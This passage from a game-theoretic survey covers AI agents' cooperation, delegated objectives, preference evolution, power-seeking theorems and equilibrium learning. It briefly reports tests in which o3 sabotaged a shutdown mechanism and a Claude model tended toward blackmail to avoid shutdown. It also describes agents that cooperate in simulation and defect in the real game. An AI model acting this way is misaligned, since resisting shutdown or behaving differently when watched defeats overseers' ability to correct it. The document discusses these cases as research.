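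Glass had Claude Opus 4.6 make all 81 decisions for nine strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol matched 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 matched 78, so the results do not depend much on the choice of model. The highest-scoring strategy, Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. It scored 59.1 in total, against 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Glass points out that everyone always taking is still a Nash equilibrium, because nobody can gain by switching alone.

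When Mirror meets itself, sharing and taking are both consistent with its rule. FairBot's rule has the same ambiguity, which Löb's theorem resolves. In Glass's tournament, the language model chose to share, which Glass attributes to the model and not to the strategy. A different model might choose to take, and the players would then need some other reason to expect cooperation.

Agents could also cooperate in more than one way. One strategy refused to share with unconditional sharers, because they support exploiters. Another refused to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Glass simulated strong selection for higher payoffs from 2,000 random starting populations. In about 80% of them, the first strategy survived and unconditional sharers died out. In the rest, the second strategy survived alongside unconditional sharers.

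### Whether neural networks are transparent enough

An AI developer can publish a model's weights, but access to them isn't enough for the proofs above, because FairBot has to prove what the other program will do. Hadfield and Koh, who raise the possibility of agents reading each other's source code, also describe the workings of neural networks as "largely mysterious". Cooper and colleagues say that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible. Oesterheld has similar doubts, and agreed with Filan that proof-based programs are better understood as a metaphor for agents with good beliefs about each other. It is uncertain whether anything like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs.

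Simulation seems more practical, because running a network does not require understanding it. But the simulation has to be indistinguishable from the real game. An agent that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, for a payoff of 5. The simulator also needs everything that affects the other agent's choice, including its instructions and memory. Even two copies of a model with identical weights are different programs if their instructions differ, so comparing weights is not enough to make Tennenholtz's construction work.

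Duclaux and colleagues consider inspection so weak that each player can always replace a program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player. They prove that the pure program equilibria then have exactly the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an agent on sample inputs has this weakness if the agent can recognise the tests.

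But partial transparency can be enough for cooperation. In another experiment with the eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability distribution over which program it was facing. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the other program that this information removed. If programs cooperated when they were at least 50% sure of facing a suitable partner, full cooperation became an equilibrium at a transparency of 7% or 14%, depending on the kind of information. When the programs had information about behaviour and required 80% confidence, the threshold was 48%. If they required certainty, full cooperation was an equilibrium only under complete transparency. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge that a large gap remains between these small programs and neural networks.

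Agents may also not want to be transparent. Oesterheld gives the example of trading programs, whose owners keep them secret because one trader's gain is largely another's loss. But a charity that wanted others to match its donations might gain by publishing the program that decides how much it gives.

A language model could avoid the problem of opaque weights by writing a short program and letting it make the decision, as Kimi K2 did. Other agents could read the program, test it and perhaps prove things about it. They would also need to know that the program, not the model, would determine the action. A smart contract, which is published code that carries out a transaction automatically, can provide this assurance for a payment, but not for an attack or for work whose quality nobody can check.

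## The claim that competition determines which goals agents have

An owner can commit an agent to a published program, which fixes how it will act, or fix only the agent's goal and let it work out what to do. Some writers expect competition to determine which goals AI agents have, regardless of what their designers want. Carlsmith raises this possibility when he asks whether good values can compete with "locust-like" ones.

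The claim that competition determines agents' goals requires a game with two stages, as in the earlier example of firms choosing plain or restrained objectives. Designers or a selection process first fix each agent's objective, and the agents then play a game in which each maximises its own. Objectives are in equilibrium if no designer could get a higher payoff by giving its agent a different one, once the agents' behaviour has adjusted to the change, so the designers' payoffs determine which objectives survive.

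### Why a firm may not want its agent to maximise profit

Fershtman and Judd (1987) showed in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* that owners who care only about profit can gain by giving their managers a different objective. John Vickers had made a similar argument in 1985. The managers could equally be AI agents. Suppose two firms sell the same product, and price minus unit cost equals 100 minus total output. Each firm tells its agent to maximise profit plus a bonus of θ per unit sold. The agents see both bonuses and then choose how much to produce.

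Agent 1 chooses its output q₁ to maximise

q₁(100 − q₁ − q₂) + θ₁q₁.

Its best response is q₁ = (100 + θ₁ − q₂)/2, and agent 2's has the same form. Solving the two equations together gives

q₁ = (100 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/3.

A larger bonus for agent 1 raises its own output and lowers agent 2's. Price minus unit cost is (100 − θ₁ − θ₂)/3, so firm 1's profit is

(100 − θ₁ − θ₂)(100 + 2θ₁ − θ₂)/9.

The bonus is only a term in the agent's objective, so it costs the firm nothing. Firm 1's profit is highest when θ₁ = (100 − θ₂)/4, and firm 2's when θ₂ = (100 − θ₁)/4. The only equilibrium is therefore a bonus of 20 for each agent. Each agent then produces 40 units, and each firm earns 800. If both agents had maximised profit alone, each would have produced 33.3 units and each firm would have earned 1,111.

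If the firms could choose only between no bonus and a bonus of 20, their profits would be as follows:

| | No bonus | Bonus of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| **No bonus** | 1111, 1111 | 711, 1244 |
| **Bonus of 20** | 1244, 711 | 800, 800 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in the choice of agents' goals. A firm gains by making its agent eager to sell, because the rival's agent expects it to sell more and cuts its own output. When both firms do this, total output rises from 67 to 80 and the price falls by 13, so the firms lose and their customers gain.

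The equilibrium objective can differ sharply from the firm's own. In Fershtman and Judd's model, managers maximise a weighted sum of profit and sales revenue, which with a constant unit cost is equivalent to adding a bonus per unit sold to profit. If the unit cost is 50, a bonus of 20 means a weight of 0.6 on profit and 0.4 on revenue. If the unit cost is 10, the same bonus means weights of −1 and 2, so an owner who wants only profit would give the manager an objective with a negative weight on profit.

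More competition does not always increase the distortion. With n firms, the same calculation gives an equilibrium bonus of 100(n − 1)/(n² + 1), which is 0 for a monopolist, 20 for two or three firms, and 8.9 for ten. Fershtman and Judd conclude that managers become profit-maximisers as the number of firms grows. But the profit on each unit shrinks even faster than the bonus, to about 1 with ten firms, so the agents still put far more weight on selling than their owners do.

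The equilibrium is unique only among objectives of this form. Suppose a firm could also order its agent to produce exactly 33.3 units. The rival could not change that agent's output, so it would do best to have its own agent produce 33.3 as well. Fershtman and Judd point out that both the ordinary outcome and the one with bonuses would then be equilibria, and that owners would probably prefer the first because it is more profitable. They avoid this problem by assuming that demand or costs are uncertain when owners choose the objectives. A fixed order is then unattractive because the owner wants the manager to respond to conditions. It would also be unattractive to a firm that deployed an AI agent for its ability to adapt.

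### When firms compete on price

Suppose instead that the two products are slightly different and the agents choose prices. Let m₁ and m₂ be the firms' margins, meaning price minus unit cost, and suppose firm 1 sells

100 − m₁ + (2/3)m₂

units, with the same formula for firm 2. If both agents maximise profit, each margin is 75 and each firm earns 5,625.

In the only equilibrium with bonuses, each bonus is −20, so each agent acts as if every sale had an extra cost of 20. The margins rise to 90, and each firm earns 6,300. The distortion has the opposite sign because the rival responds differently. An agent does best to produce less when its rival produces more, but to raise its price when its rival raises its own. A firm therefore wants an aggressive agent when agents choose quantities and a restrained one when they choose prices. The restraint benefits both firms and makes their customers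 worse off.

Competition by itself therefore does not favour aggressive goals. The result also depends on which objectives designers can choose. Miller and Pazgal (2001) prove in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* that if owners have enough control over their managers' incentives, the outcome is the same whether the managers choose prices or quantities. With linear demand and constant unit costs, basing a manager's objective on both firms' profits gives owners enough control.

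In the example just given, agents who set prices would then value each unit of the rival's profit at 0.5, while agents who set quantities would value it at −0.25. In both cases the margins would be 100 and each firm would earn 6,667. Customers would therefore see the same prices whether the agents were benevolent or spiteful towards the rival firm. How agents behave in a market may thus reveal little about how they would behave elsewhere.

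Fershtman and Judd suggest that rewarding a manager for a competitor's profits might be illegal, because it so clearly helps firms collude. A regulator would have more trouble finding an objective that a neural network acquired in training than a clause in a manager's contract.

### When rivals cannot see an agent's objective

A bonus helps a firm only by changing what the rival's agent does. If that agent cannot see the bonus, it cannot respond when the bonus changes. Suppose both firms are expected to use a bonus of 20 in the quantity game, so the rival produces 40. If one firm secretly removed its bonus, its agent would produce 30 instead of 40, and the firm would earn 900 instead of 800. For any fixed output by the rival, a firm earns most if its agent maximises profit. The only equilibrium outcome is therefore the ordinary one, in which each firm earns 1,111.

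Hidden objectives help the firms when they compete on quantity but hurt them when they compete on price, where profit falls from 6,300 to 5,625. The effect on customers is the opposite, so a rule requiring firms to disclose their agents' objectives could help customers when firms compete on quantity but harm them when firms compete on price.

Partial visibility leads to partial distortion. Suppose each agent sees the rival's true bonus with probability d and otherwise assumes that it is the equilibrium bonus, and its rival knows which of these has happened. In the quantity game, the equilibrium bonus is then

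θ = 200d/(9 + d).

It is 20 if the rival always sees the bonus, about 10.5 if the rival sees it half the time, and about 2.2 if the rival sees it one time in ten.

Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's incentives, partly because contracts rarely change and repeated play would reveal the incentives. They also note that each owner wants its own manager's incentives to be known. But rivals cannot rely on an announcement alone, since a firm that has announced a bonus of 20 would gain by secretly removing it. Such a change is easy to make with AI agents. Hadfield and Koh note that the instructions a company adds to users' prompts are generally hidden, so a rival may know which model a firm uses but not what the firm has told it to do. A published objective would have the effect described here only if rivals could verify it, and verifying it raises the same difficulties as reading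 a neural network's code.

### Objectives that spread by selection

Biologists and economists study a version of the two-stage game in which nobody chooses the objectives. Agents play a game in pairs, their preferences determine how they act, and their payoffs determine how many copies of those preferences the next generation contains. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced this method, now called the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992.

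*What to maximize if you must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves that when agents can see each other's preferences, selection usually does not favour those that care only about the payoffs that determine their success. In almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's true payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. No process in which more successful preferences spread faster will eliminate all such distortions, so the population does not converge to maximising true payoffs.

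The quantity game shows why even a small distortion can be worthwhile. Suppose neither agent has a bonus and one firm introduces a bonus of 1. If the rival did not react, the firm would lose only about 0.25 in profit, because its agent's output was already optimal and small departures from an optimum reduce profit very little. But the rival reacts by producing less, so the firm's profit rises from 1,111 to 1,122. In the price game, a small bonus would reduce profit and a small charge would raise it. The theorem therefore rules out a population of pure payoff-maximisers, but it does not determine what the agents will want instead, including whether selection will make them ruthless or kind.

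*Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) gives more precise results for a population whose members meet at random to play a two-person game. If the players can see each other's preferences, any stable outcome must be efficient. If they can't, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game with the true payoffs. In that case every strict equilibrium is also stable, where strict means that a player who switched strategies alone would do worse.

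In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, mutual defection is a strict Nash equilibrium, so it is stable when agents can't see each other's preferences. When they can, a few agents who cooperate only with their own kind can spread through a population of defectors, for the same reason that FairBot could.

This result differs from that of the quantity game, in which visible objectives left both firms worse off, because each firm there had one fixed rival and could choose only a bonus. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, any preferences can appear and newcomers sometimes meet each other, so a group that treats its own members well can displace one that does not. The outcome is efficient only for the players. If they are firms that set prices, it may be successful collusion against their customers.

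For outcomes in pure strategies, Dekel and colleagues show that these results mostly still hold if players can almost always, or almost never, see each other's preferences, except that even a very small chance of seeing them can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium. Consider the assurance game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, in a population where everyone defects. A few newcomers are indifferent between all outcomes, so they are willing to cooperate with newcomers they recognise and defect against everyone else. If each recognises another with probability d, their average payoff when they meet is 1 + 2d². For any positive d, this is more than the payoff of 1 from mutual defection. When d is 0.1, it is only 1.02, so the newcomers would spread slowly.

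Selection can also favour cooperative preferences that other agents cannot observe, provided that similar agents tend to meet. In 2013, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull studied agents that put weight 1 − κ on their own payoff and weight κ on the payoff they would get if the other player acted as they do. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, selection favours agents whose κ equals the degree of assortment, σ, which measures how much more often agents meet their own kind than they would by chance.

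In the same prisoner's dilemma, an agent facing a cooperator values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ = 5 − 4κ, so it cooperates if κ is at least 1/2. A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability σ, so its average payoff is 5 − 4σ, while cooperators get 3. Selection therefore keeps defectors from spreading if σ is at least 1/2, the same threshold as for κ.

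Copies of one AI model can meet each other often just because the model is popular, without the assortment this result requires. If a model controls 60% of agents and partners meet at random, every agent has a 60% chance of meeting one controlled by that model, whatever its own goals are. Assortment occurs only if something brings similar agents together, such as a platform that connects only agents from the same developer.

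Agents could also choose their own partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that selection can then favour two classes of preferences that combine selfishness with efficiency, rather than purely selfish or purely efficient ones, because the combinations sustain efficient play while protecting agents from exploitation. If agents have incomplete information, only the class that combines efficiency with parochialism keeps its advantage. Parochialism here means selfishness on behalf of one's group, and it makes agents keener to sort themselves into groups. AI agents that cooperated in this way would not necessarily cooperate with people.

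### Power-seeking theorems are not equilibrium claims

The instrumental convergence argument also predicts what AI agents will want without requiring knowledge of their designers' intentions. Survival, resources and other forms of power help with almost any final goal, so agents with very different final goals may all seek them. The most prominent formal versions of the argument model a single optimiser in a fixed environment, where no other player chooses a response. They therefore do not establish an equilibrium in actions, and they include no process that selects the agent's final goals.

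Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines the theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They define an agent's power in a state s as

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)],

where γ is the discount factor, R(s) is the reward in that state, and V(s) is the highest discounted total reward the agent could get from there. The average is over the reward functions the agent might have. One state offers at least as many options as another if, after some relabelling of states, it allows everything the other does. Turner and colleagues prove that such a state gives at least as much power under most ways of reassigning rewards to states, and that keeping options open tends to be optimal in the same sense.

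For example, suppose a very patient agent can settle permanently in any of three states, one of which is being shut down. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these states. In four of them, the highest reward is in one of the other two states, so the agent avoids shutdown. If there were nine other states instead of two, the agent would avoid shutdown under 90% of the assignments.

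Thorstad argues that such counting does not show how likely a trained agent is to avoid shutdown. Most ways of permuting a person's values would make robbery attractive, but people do not get their values by picking a permutation at random. Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If Dreamland had enough states, the same theorems would imply that most reward functions favour entering it, so developers could use it to contain their agents. Anyone who objects that an agent would value all those similar states alike is conceding that counting states does not reliably predict what agents will do.

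Thorstad also objects that an agent may find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few of them would rob a bank to get it, because they also care about other things. To predict catastrophe, one must show that agents would pursue power even if this permanently disempowered humanity. Thorstad thinks neither the theorems nor the usual informal arguments show this.

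Part of Thorstad's evidence is that GPT-4o refused to infect people with tumours to speed up research when it was asked to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible. An answer about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a model would do. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. These tests show that some models resist shutdown in some situations, but they don't show that those models would accept a catastrophe to avoid it.

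Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the claim. In the paper's model, an agent faces a series of choices and chance events that end in one of finitely many outcomes, and its power is the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that its utilities come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent between all outcomes. If one position offers every distribution that another does and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

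But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what such an agent will choose. Suppose there are four outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and make the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to each of the others has an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to each of the others has an expected utility of 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position most agents prefer therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common.

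Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most informative about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, since almost any goal would make that attractive. It may reveal little in a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. Tarsney also assumes almost complete ignorance of an agent's goals, whereas a claim about competition is supposed to show which goals agents will have. For example, if every firm gives its agent a bonus of 20, the agents' goals are not random.

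Agents can also seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who would each defer to anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and will not defer. Tarsney leaves open when most agents would share the goal of disempowering others.

Researchers have studied part of this question by extending Turner and colleagues' measure of power to two agents, a "human" and an "AI", on a three-by-three grid. The human first learns the best way to move for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The researchers then fix the human's behaviour, let the AI learn its best response, and calculate each agent's power in all 81 combinations of positions.

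When the human and the AI always had the same rewards, positions that gave one more power also gave the other more. When their rewards were unrelated, positions that gave the AI more power tended to give the human less, with a correlation of about −0.5, even though the agents could pass through each other and had no way to fight. The correlation between their power rose to zero when the correlation between their rewards was about 0.2, though this figure depends on how the researchers mixed shared and unrelated rewards.

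These results suggest that agents can compete for power without having opposed goals. The results do not describe a Nash equilibrium, because the AI plays a best response to the human but the human never adjusts to the AI. The researchers deliberately avoided equilibrium because a game may have several equilibria, so an agent's power "at equilibrium" might not be a single number. A human who could adapt might lose less power, or might find ways to reduce the AI's power.

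### Choosing goals for AI agents

Hadfield and Koh describe a "preference selection game" in which people first choose the reward functions of their AI agents, and the agents then bargain. Earlier work on bargaining found that people often do better by delegating to someone less desperate for a deal than they are. In practice, a person can shape a human negotiator's preferences only to a limited extent, but may have much more control over an AI agent's. Hadfield and Koh warn of a possible race to the bottom that destroys the gains from agreement.

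Whether competition produces a race to the bottom depends on what two tough agents do when they meet. Suppose two people can share 10, and each sends either a flexible agent or a tough one. Two flexible agents split the money equally. A tough agent gets 7 from a flexible one and leaves it 3. If two tough agents eventually agree after a costly delay and get 3.5 each, sending a tough agent is the dominant strategy, and the only equilibrium is for both people to do so. If two tough agents never agree and both get nothing, the game is chicken. It has two equilibria in which one person sends a tough agent and the other a flexible one, and a mixed equilibrium in which each person sends a tough agent 40% of the time, so bargaining fails 16% of the time.

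Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study what happens after people have chosen their agents. A delegation game has two sets of payoffs for the same actions, one for the agents and one for the people they act for, called principals. The paper separates control, which is whether an agent does what its principal wants, from cooperation, which is whether the agents do well together. Either can fail because preferences differ or because agents are not capable enough. Alignment is measured by rescaling an agent's payoffs and its principal's and comparing them, so that identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0.

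In one example from Sourbut and colleagues, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beachfront road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach. The motorway is the dominant choice because it yields 3 rather than 2 if the other car takes the motorway, and 6 rather than 0 if the other car takes the beachfront road. Both cars therefore get 3, although they would average 4 if they took different roads. If the passengers' payoffs are the same as their cars', control is perfect, but the passengers still get less than that average. They prove that the principals' loss in the only equilibrium can be arbitrarily large even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its own principal and always plays a best response.

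A further problem in the quantity game is that the principals do not want perfectly aligned agents. The two firms could earn 1,250 each by acting together. Each earns 139 less than this with aligned agents, and 450 less with the agents they choose in equilibrium. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents, so their measures show how much principals lose under a given set of objectives, but not which objectives competition would produce.

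Hadfield and Koh distinguish which AI preferences evolutionary forces would favour from which ones people would choose. They point to the work of Dekel and colleagues as an approach to the evolutionary question, but do not offer a prediction. They also caution that recent work disputes whether language models have stable preferences at all. If a model's preferences change with the wording of its instructions, selection among models may not favour any particular goals.

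It is also unclear whose payoffs would decide which AI agents spread. Developers copy the models that customers buy, and Hadfield and Koh note that an agent's value to one buyer may depend on which agents other buyers have. If agents work best with others of their own type, several types could each be an equilibrium, and an early lead could decide which one dominates. If one type does best by exploiting another, buyers would have a reason to switch to it once the other became common. Hadfield and Koh leave open which of these patterns the market will follow.

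## The claim that reasoning agents will learn to play an equilibrium

Finding the equilibria of a game does not explain why agents would play one. In the assurance game, an agent that expects cooperation may meet one that expects defection, so the outcome is not an equilibrium. The agents need correct expectations about each other, which they might work out before they play or learn by playing many times. Kang (2026) argues in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that ordinary language models can learn to play an equilibrium without special training.

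### What players would need to know in advance

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) starts with a simple case. Suppose each player knows its own payoffs and what the others will do, and is rational, meaning that it maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs. It follows almost directly from the definition that the players' choices form a Nash equilibrium, because each choice is a best response to the others.

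Usually a player has only a conjecture about the other player, meaning a probability distribution over that player's actions. For two players, Aumann and Brandenburger prove that the conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, the other's conjecture, and that both are rational. Any action that the column player thinks the row player might choose must be a best response to the row player's conjecture, because the column player knows that the row player is rational and knows the row player's payoffs and conjecture. The same is true with the players exchanged, so each conjecture puts weight only on best responses to the other.

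These conditions are weaker than the common knowledge that game theorists often assume. Each player must know the three facts, but need not know that the other knows them. The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident.

However, the theorem shows that the players' beliefs are in equilibrium, not their actions. Suppose each player in the assurance game believes that the other will cooperate with probability 1/2. These beliefs match the mixed equilibrium and leave both players indifferent between their actions. One may then cooperate and get 0 while the other defects and gets 2, without either making a mistake.

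With three or more players, two of them may have different conjectures about a third. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore add two conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) cites three later papers that reach the same results with somewhat weaker assumptions about common knowledge.

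None of this explains how players come to know each other's conjectures. Two copies of a language model with identical instructions might predict each other's beliefs fairly well, but models from competing developers have less basis for doing so. Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players could reach a common prior on their own if they know that they are all rational and that their beliefs will turn out to be correct. These two assumptions can contradict each other, although they are consistent in two-player zero-sum games.

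Equilibrium play is also easier to justify in two-player zero-sum games. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) derives it from two conditions on which actions the players consider plausible. All of a player's plausible actions must be best responses to a single belief about the opponent, and they must remain plausible when the players discard the implausible ones. Almost every such game has only one equilibrium, and in those games the conditions also determine which equilibrium the players use.

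### Learning from repeated play

Players who do not know each other's strategies might learn them by playing. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, study players who know their own payoffs and play the same game infinitely many times. Each player starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the strategies the others might be using, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every round. Each player always plays a best response to its current beliefs.

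Kalai and Lehrer prove that such players eventually predict future play accurately, and that their play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. The main condition is that each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others are using. More generally, it is enough that no player rules out anything that has a positive chance of happening.

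A small grain of truth can be enough because evidence accumulates quickly. Suppose an agent playing matching pennies thinks there is a 1% chance that its opponent always shows heads and a 99% chance that the opponent tosses a fair coin. Each time the opponent shows heads, the odds of "always heads" double. After ten heads in a row, the agent's probability for "always heads" is about 91%, and after twenty it is about 99.99%.

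A learning opponent changes its behaviour as it learns, but its strategy stays the same, because a strategy is a plan for every possible history and so includes the opponent's way of learning. The difficulty is that the prior has to allow for a plan as complicated as another agent's whole method of learning.

Even with a grain of truth, the players learn only about situations that arise. Suppose two agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma are each certain that the other will always defect, but each would in fact cooperate forever if the other cooperated once. Both defect in every round, as each predicted, so neither has reason to revise its beliefs. They play as they would in the equilibrium of permanent defection, but if they are patient, their strategies are not an equilibrium, because either could gain by cooperating once and then defecting while the other keeps cooperating. Kalai and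 Lehrer's theorem therefore concerns the path of play, which can be bad for every player.

### When prediction and optimisation conflict

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, questions whether players can be expected to have a grain of truth unless they are already close to equilibrium. Even players who give some weight to every reasonably simple strategy may lack one, because the best response to such beliefs may be a strategy that the players did not consider.

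Nachbar illustrates this with matching pennies. Suppose each player believes that the other will always show heads, always show tails, or toss a fair coin in every round, and gives each possibility some weight. A player with these beliefs could learn to predict any of the three strategies. But none of the three is a best response, because none uses what the player learns. One best response is to choose a side in the first round and then, in every later round, show the side that beats the opponent's first move.

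If both players do this, learning can fail. Suppose both show heads in the first round. The row player, who wants to match, expects more heads and keeps showing heads. The column player, who wants to differ, switches permanently to tails. After the second round, the row player has seen both heads and tails and concludes that the column player is tossing a coin. It therefore sees no reason to change, and loses every round from then on. In the only equilibrium of repeated matching pennies, by contrast, both players randomise evenly in every round.

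Adding more strategies to the list does not solve the problem. Nachbar considers sets of strategies that treat players and actions alike and include simple variations of their members. One example is the set of all strategies that a finite computer program can carry out. For any deterministic strategy in such a set, the set also contains an opposing strategy that would beat it in every round of matching pennies. A player who could learn to predict that opponent would eventually stop playing the losing strategy. So if players can learn to predict everything in the set, their best responses lie outside it. If the set is enlarged to include those responses, the best responses to the larger set are more complicated still.

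The conflict arises for sufficiently impatient players in any game where neither player has a weakly dominant strategy, meaning one that is never worse than an alternative and sometimes better. In matching pennies and several other games, it arises however patient the players are. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result. Both papers rule out a guarantee that learning will succeed based only on open-mindedness and optimisation. They do not prove that learning must fail, and Nachbar says explicitly that it might succeed.

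Uncertainty about payoffs can make it even harder for players to learn an equilibrium. Dean Foster and Peyton Young's *Impossibility of predicting* (2001) showed that in some very simple games of incomplete information, rational players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to equilibrium. AI agents from different developers may well be unsure of each other's objectives.

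### Agents that can hold beliefs about each other

Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of idealised reasoning agents, have looked for a large class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about strategies in the class. Ordinary computer programs do not form such a class. If a program could always predict what programs like itself would do, then a program could predict its own output and do the opposite, which is a contradiction.

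A reflective oracle avoids this contradiction by randomising. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions of the form "does this program output 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where the oracle may answer at random. A mixed strategy resolves matching pennies in the same way.

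In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) use such an oracle to construct a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the class. Agents using these strategies can therefore give positive probability to one another's actual strategies. When they know the game they are repeating, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold and the agents' play approaches an approximate equilibrium, even in games that have only mixed equilibria.

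If the agents do not know the game, always choosing the best action given current beliefs may stop them from exploring enough. An earlier version of this work, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), gives an example in which a Bayesian agent plays badly for this reason. Both papers therefore use Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. These agents also converge to an approximate equilibrium.

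This result answers the question of whether agents can consistently hold beliefs about agents like themselves, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI systems. The strategies are only limit-computable, so a program can produce better and better approximations but can't compute how close they are. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, whose answers already make their beliefs about each other consistent. Nachbar argued that agents who both predict and optimise must be partly in equilibrium before they start, and the shared oracle provides that partial equilibrium. In a game with several equilibria, the choice of oracle can determine which one they play.

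### A theorem for language models

Kang's theorem builds on a different reply to Nachbar. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that players need to predict only what happens when everyone plays well, not every possible course of play.

Suppose two players each get 1 if they choose the same side of a coin and 0 if they do not. Nachbar's argument applies to this game because an opponent might mismatch in every round. But that opponent would also get 0 in every round, so players who optimise and predict each other would never keep mismatching. In matching pennies, by contrast, an opponent who beats a player in every round is playing optimally, so the player cannot rule out losing every round.

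Norman identifies the harder games by comparing two payoffs for each player. The first is the player's minmax payoff. The second is the most the player can get by committing to a single action when the opponent then chooses a best response, with ties broken against the player. If the second payoff is below the first for every player, the game is in a class Norman calls MM\*. Nachbar's own condition, MM, lets the opponent choose any reply, including one that is bad for the opponent.

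In matching pennies, each player's minmax payoff is 0, because an opponent who tosses a coin holds the player to 0. If the row player commits to either heads or tails, the column player can choose the other side, which gives the row player −1. The column player also gets −1 in the worst case after committing to either side. Since −1 is less than the minmax payoff for both players, the game is in MM\*.

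In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the minmax payoff is 1. The other player defects whichever action a player commits to, so committing to cooperate yields 0 and committing to defect yields 1. The best commitment therefore yields 1, which is not less than the minmax payoff, so the game is not in MM\*. The table gives the results for these games and for the game of choosing the same side.

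| Game | Minmax payoff | Best commitment against any reply | Best commitment against a best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching pennies** | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| **Choosing the same side** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Norman proves that the conflict between prediction and optimisation remains in MM\* games if players are impatient and the set of strategies is broad. Norman also gives examples of games outside this class in which learning succeeds, including coordination games between players who know that neither strategy depends on play more than a certain number of rounds back. Games outside the class don't have this obstacle, but their players are not guaranteed to learn.

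Kang assumes that the game is outside MM\*, and describes this as excluding games without a pure equilibrium. The exclusion is somewhat narrower than that. In the version of Saklakov's game above whose only equilibrium is mixed, a human decides whether to trust or preempt an AGI. The human's minmax payoff is 1, which is what preempting yields if the AGI is certain to fight. But a human who commits to preempting gets 2, because the AGI's best response is to cooperate. The game therefore satisfies Kang's assumption despite having no pure equilibrium, while purely adversarial games like matching pennies are excluded.

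Kang also assumes that every agent has a grain of truth, sees all past moves and, in the main version, knows the payoffs. But Kang's agents choose differently from Kalai and Lehrer's players, who always find an exact best response to their beliefs. A language model produces its answers partly at random, and experiments have found that models often fail to act on the probabilities they state. Kang therefore models an agent that draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy from its current beliefs and plays a best response to that hypothesis alone.

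Drawing a single hypothesis has a cost, but the cost shrinks as the agent learns. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Kang proves that the agent's expected payoff is below the best available by at most

1 − Σ p(h)²,

where p(h) is the probability the agent gives to hypothesis h. This is the chance that two independent draws would give different hypotheses. If the agent is 90% sure of one hypothesis and gives 10% to another, the loss is at most 0.18. At 99% and 1%, it is at most about 0.02.

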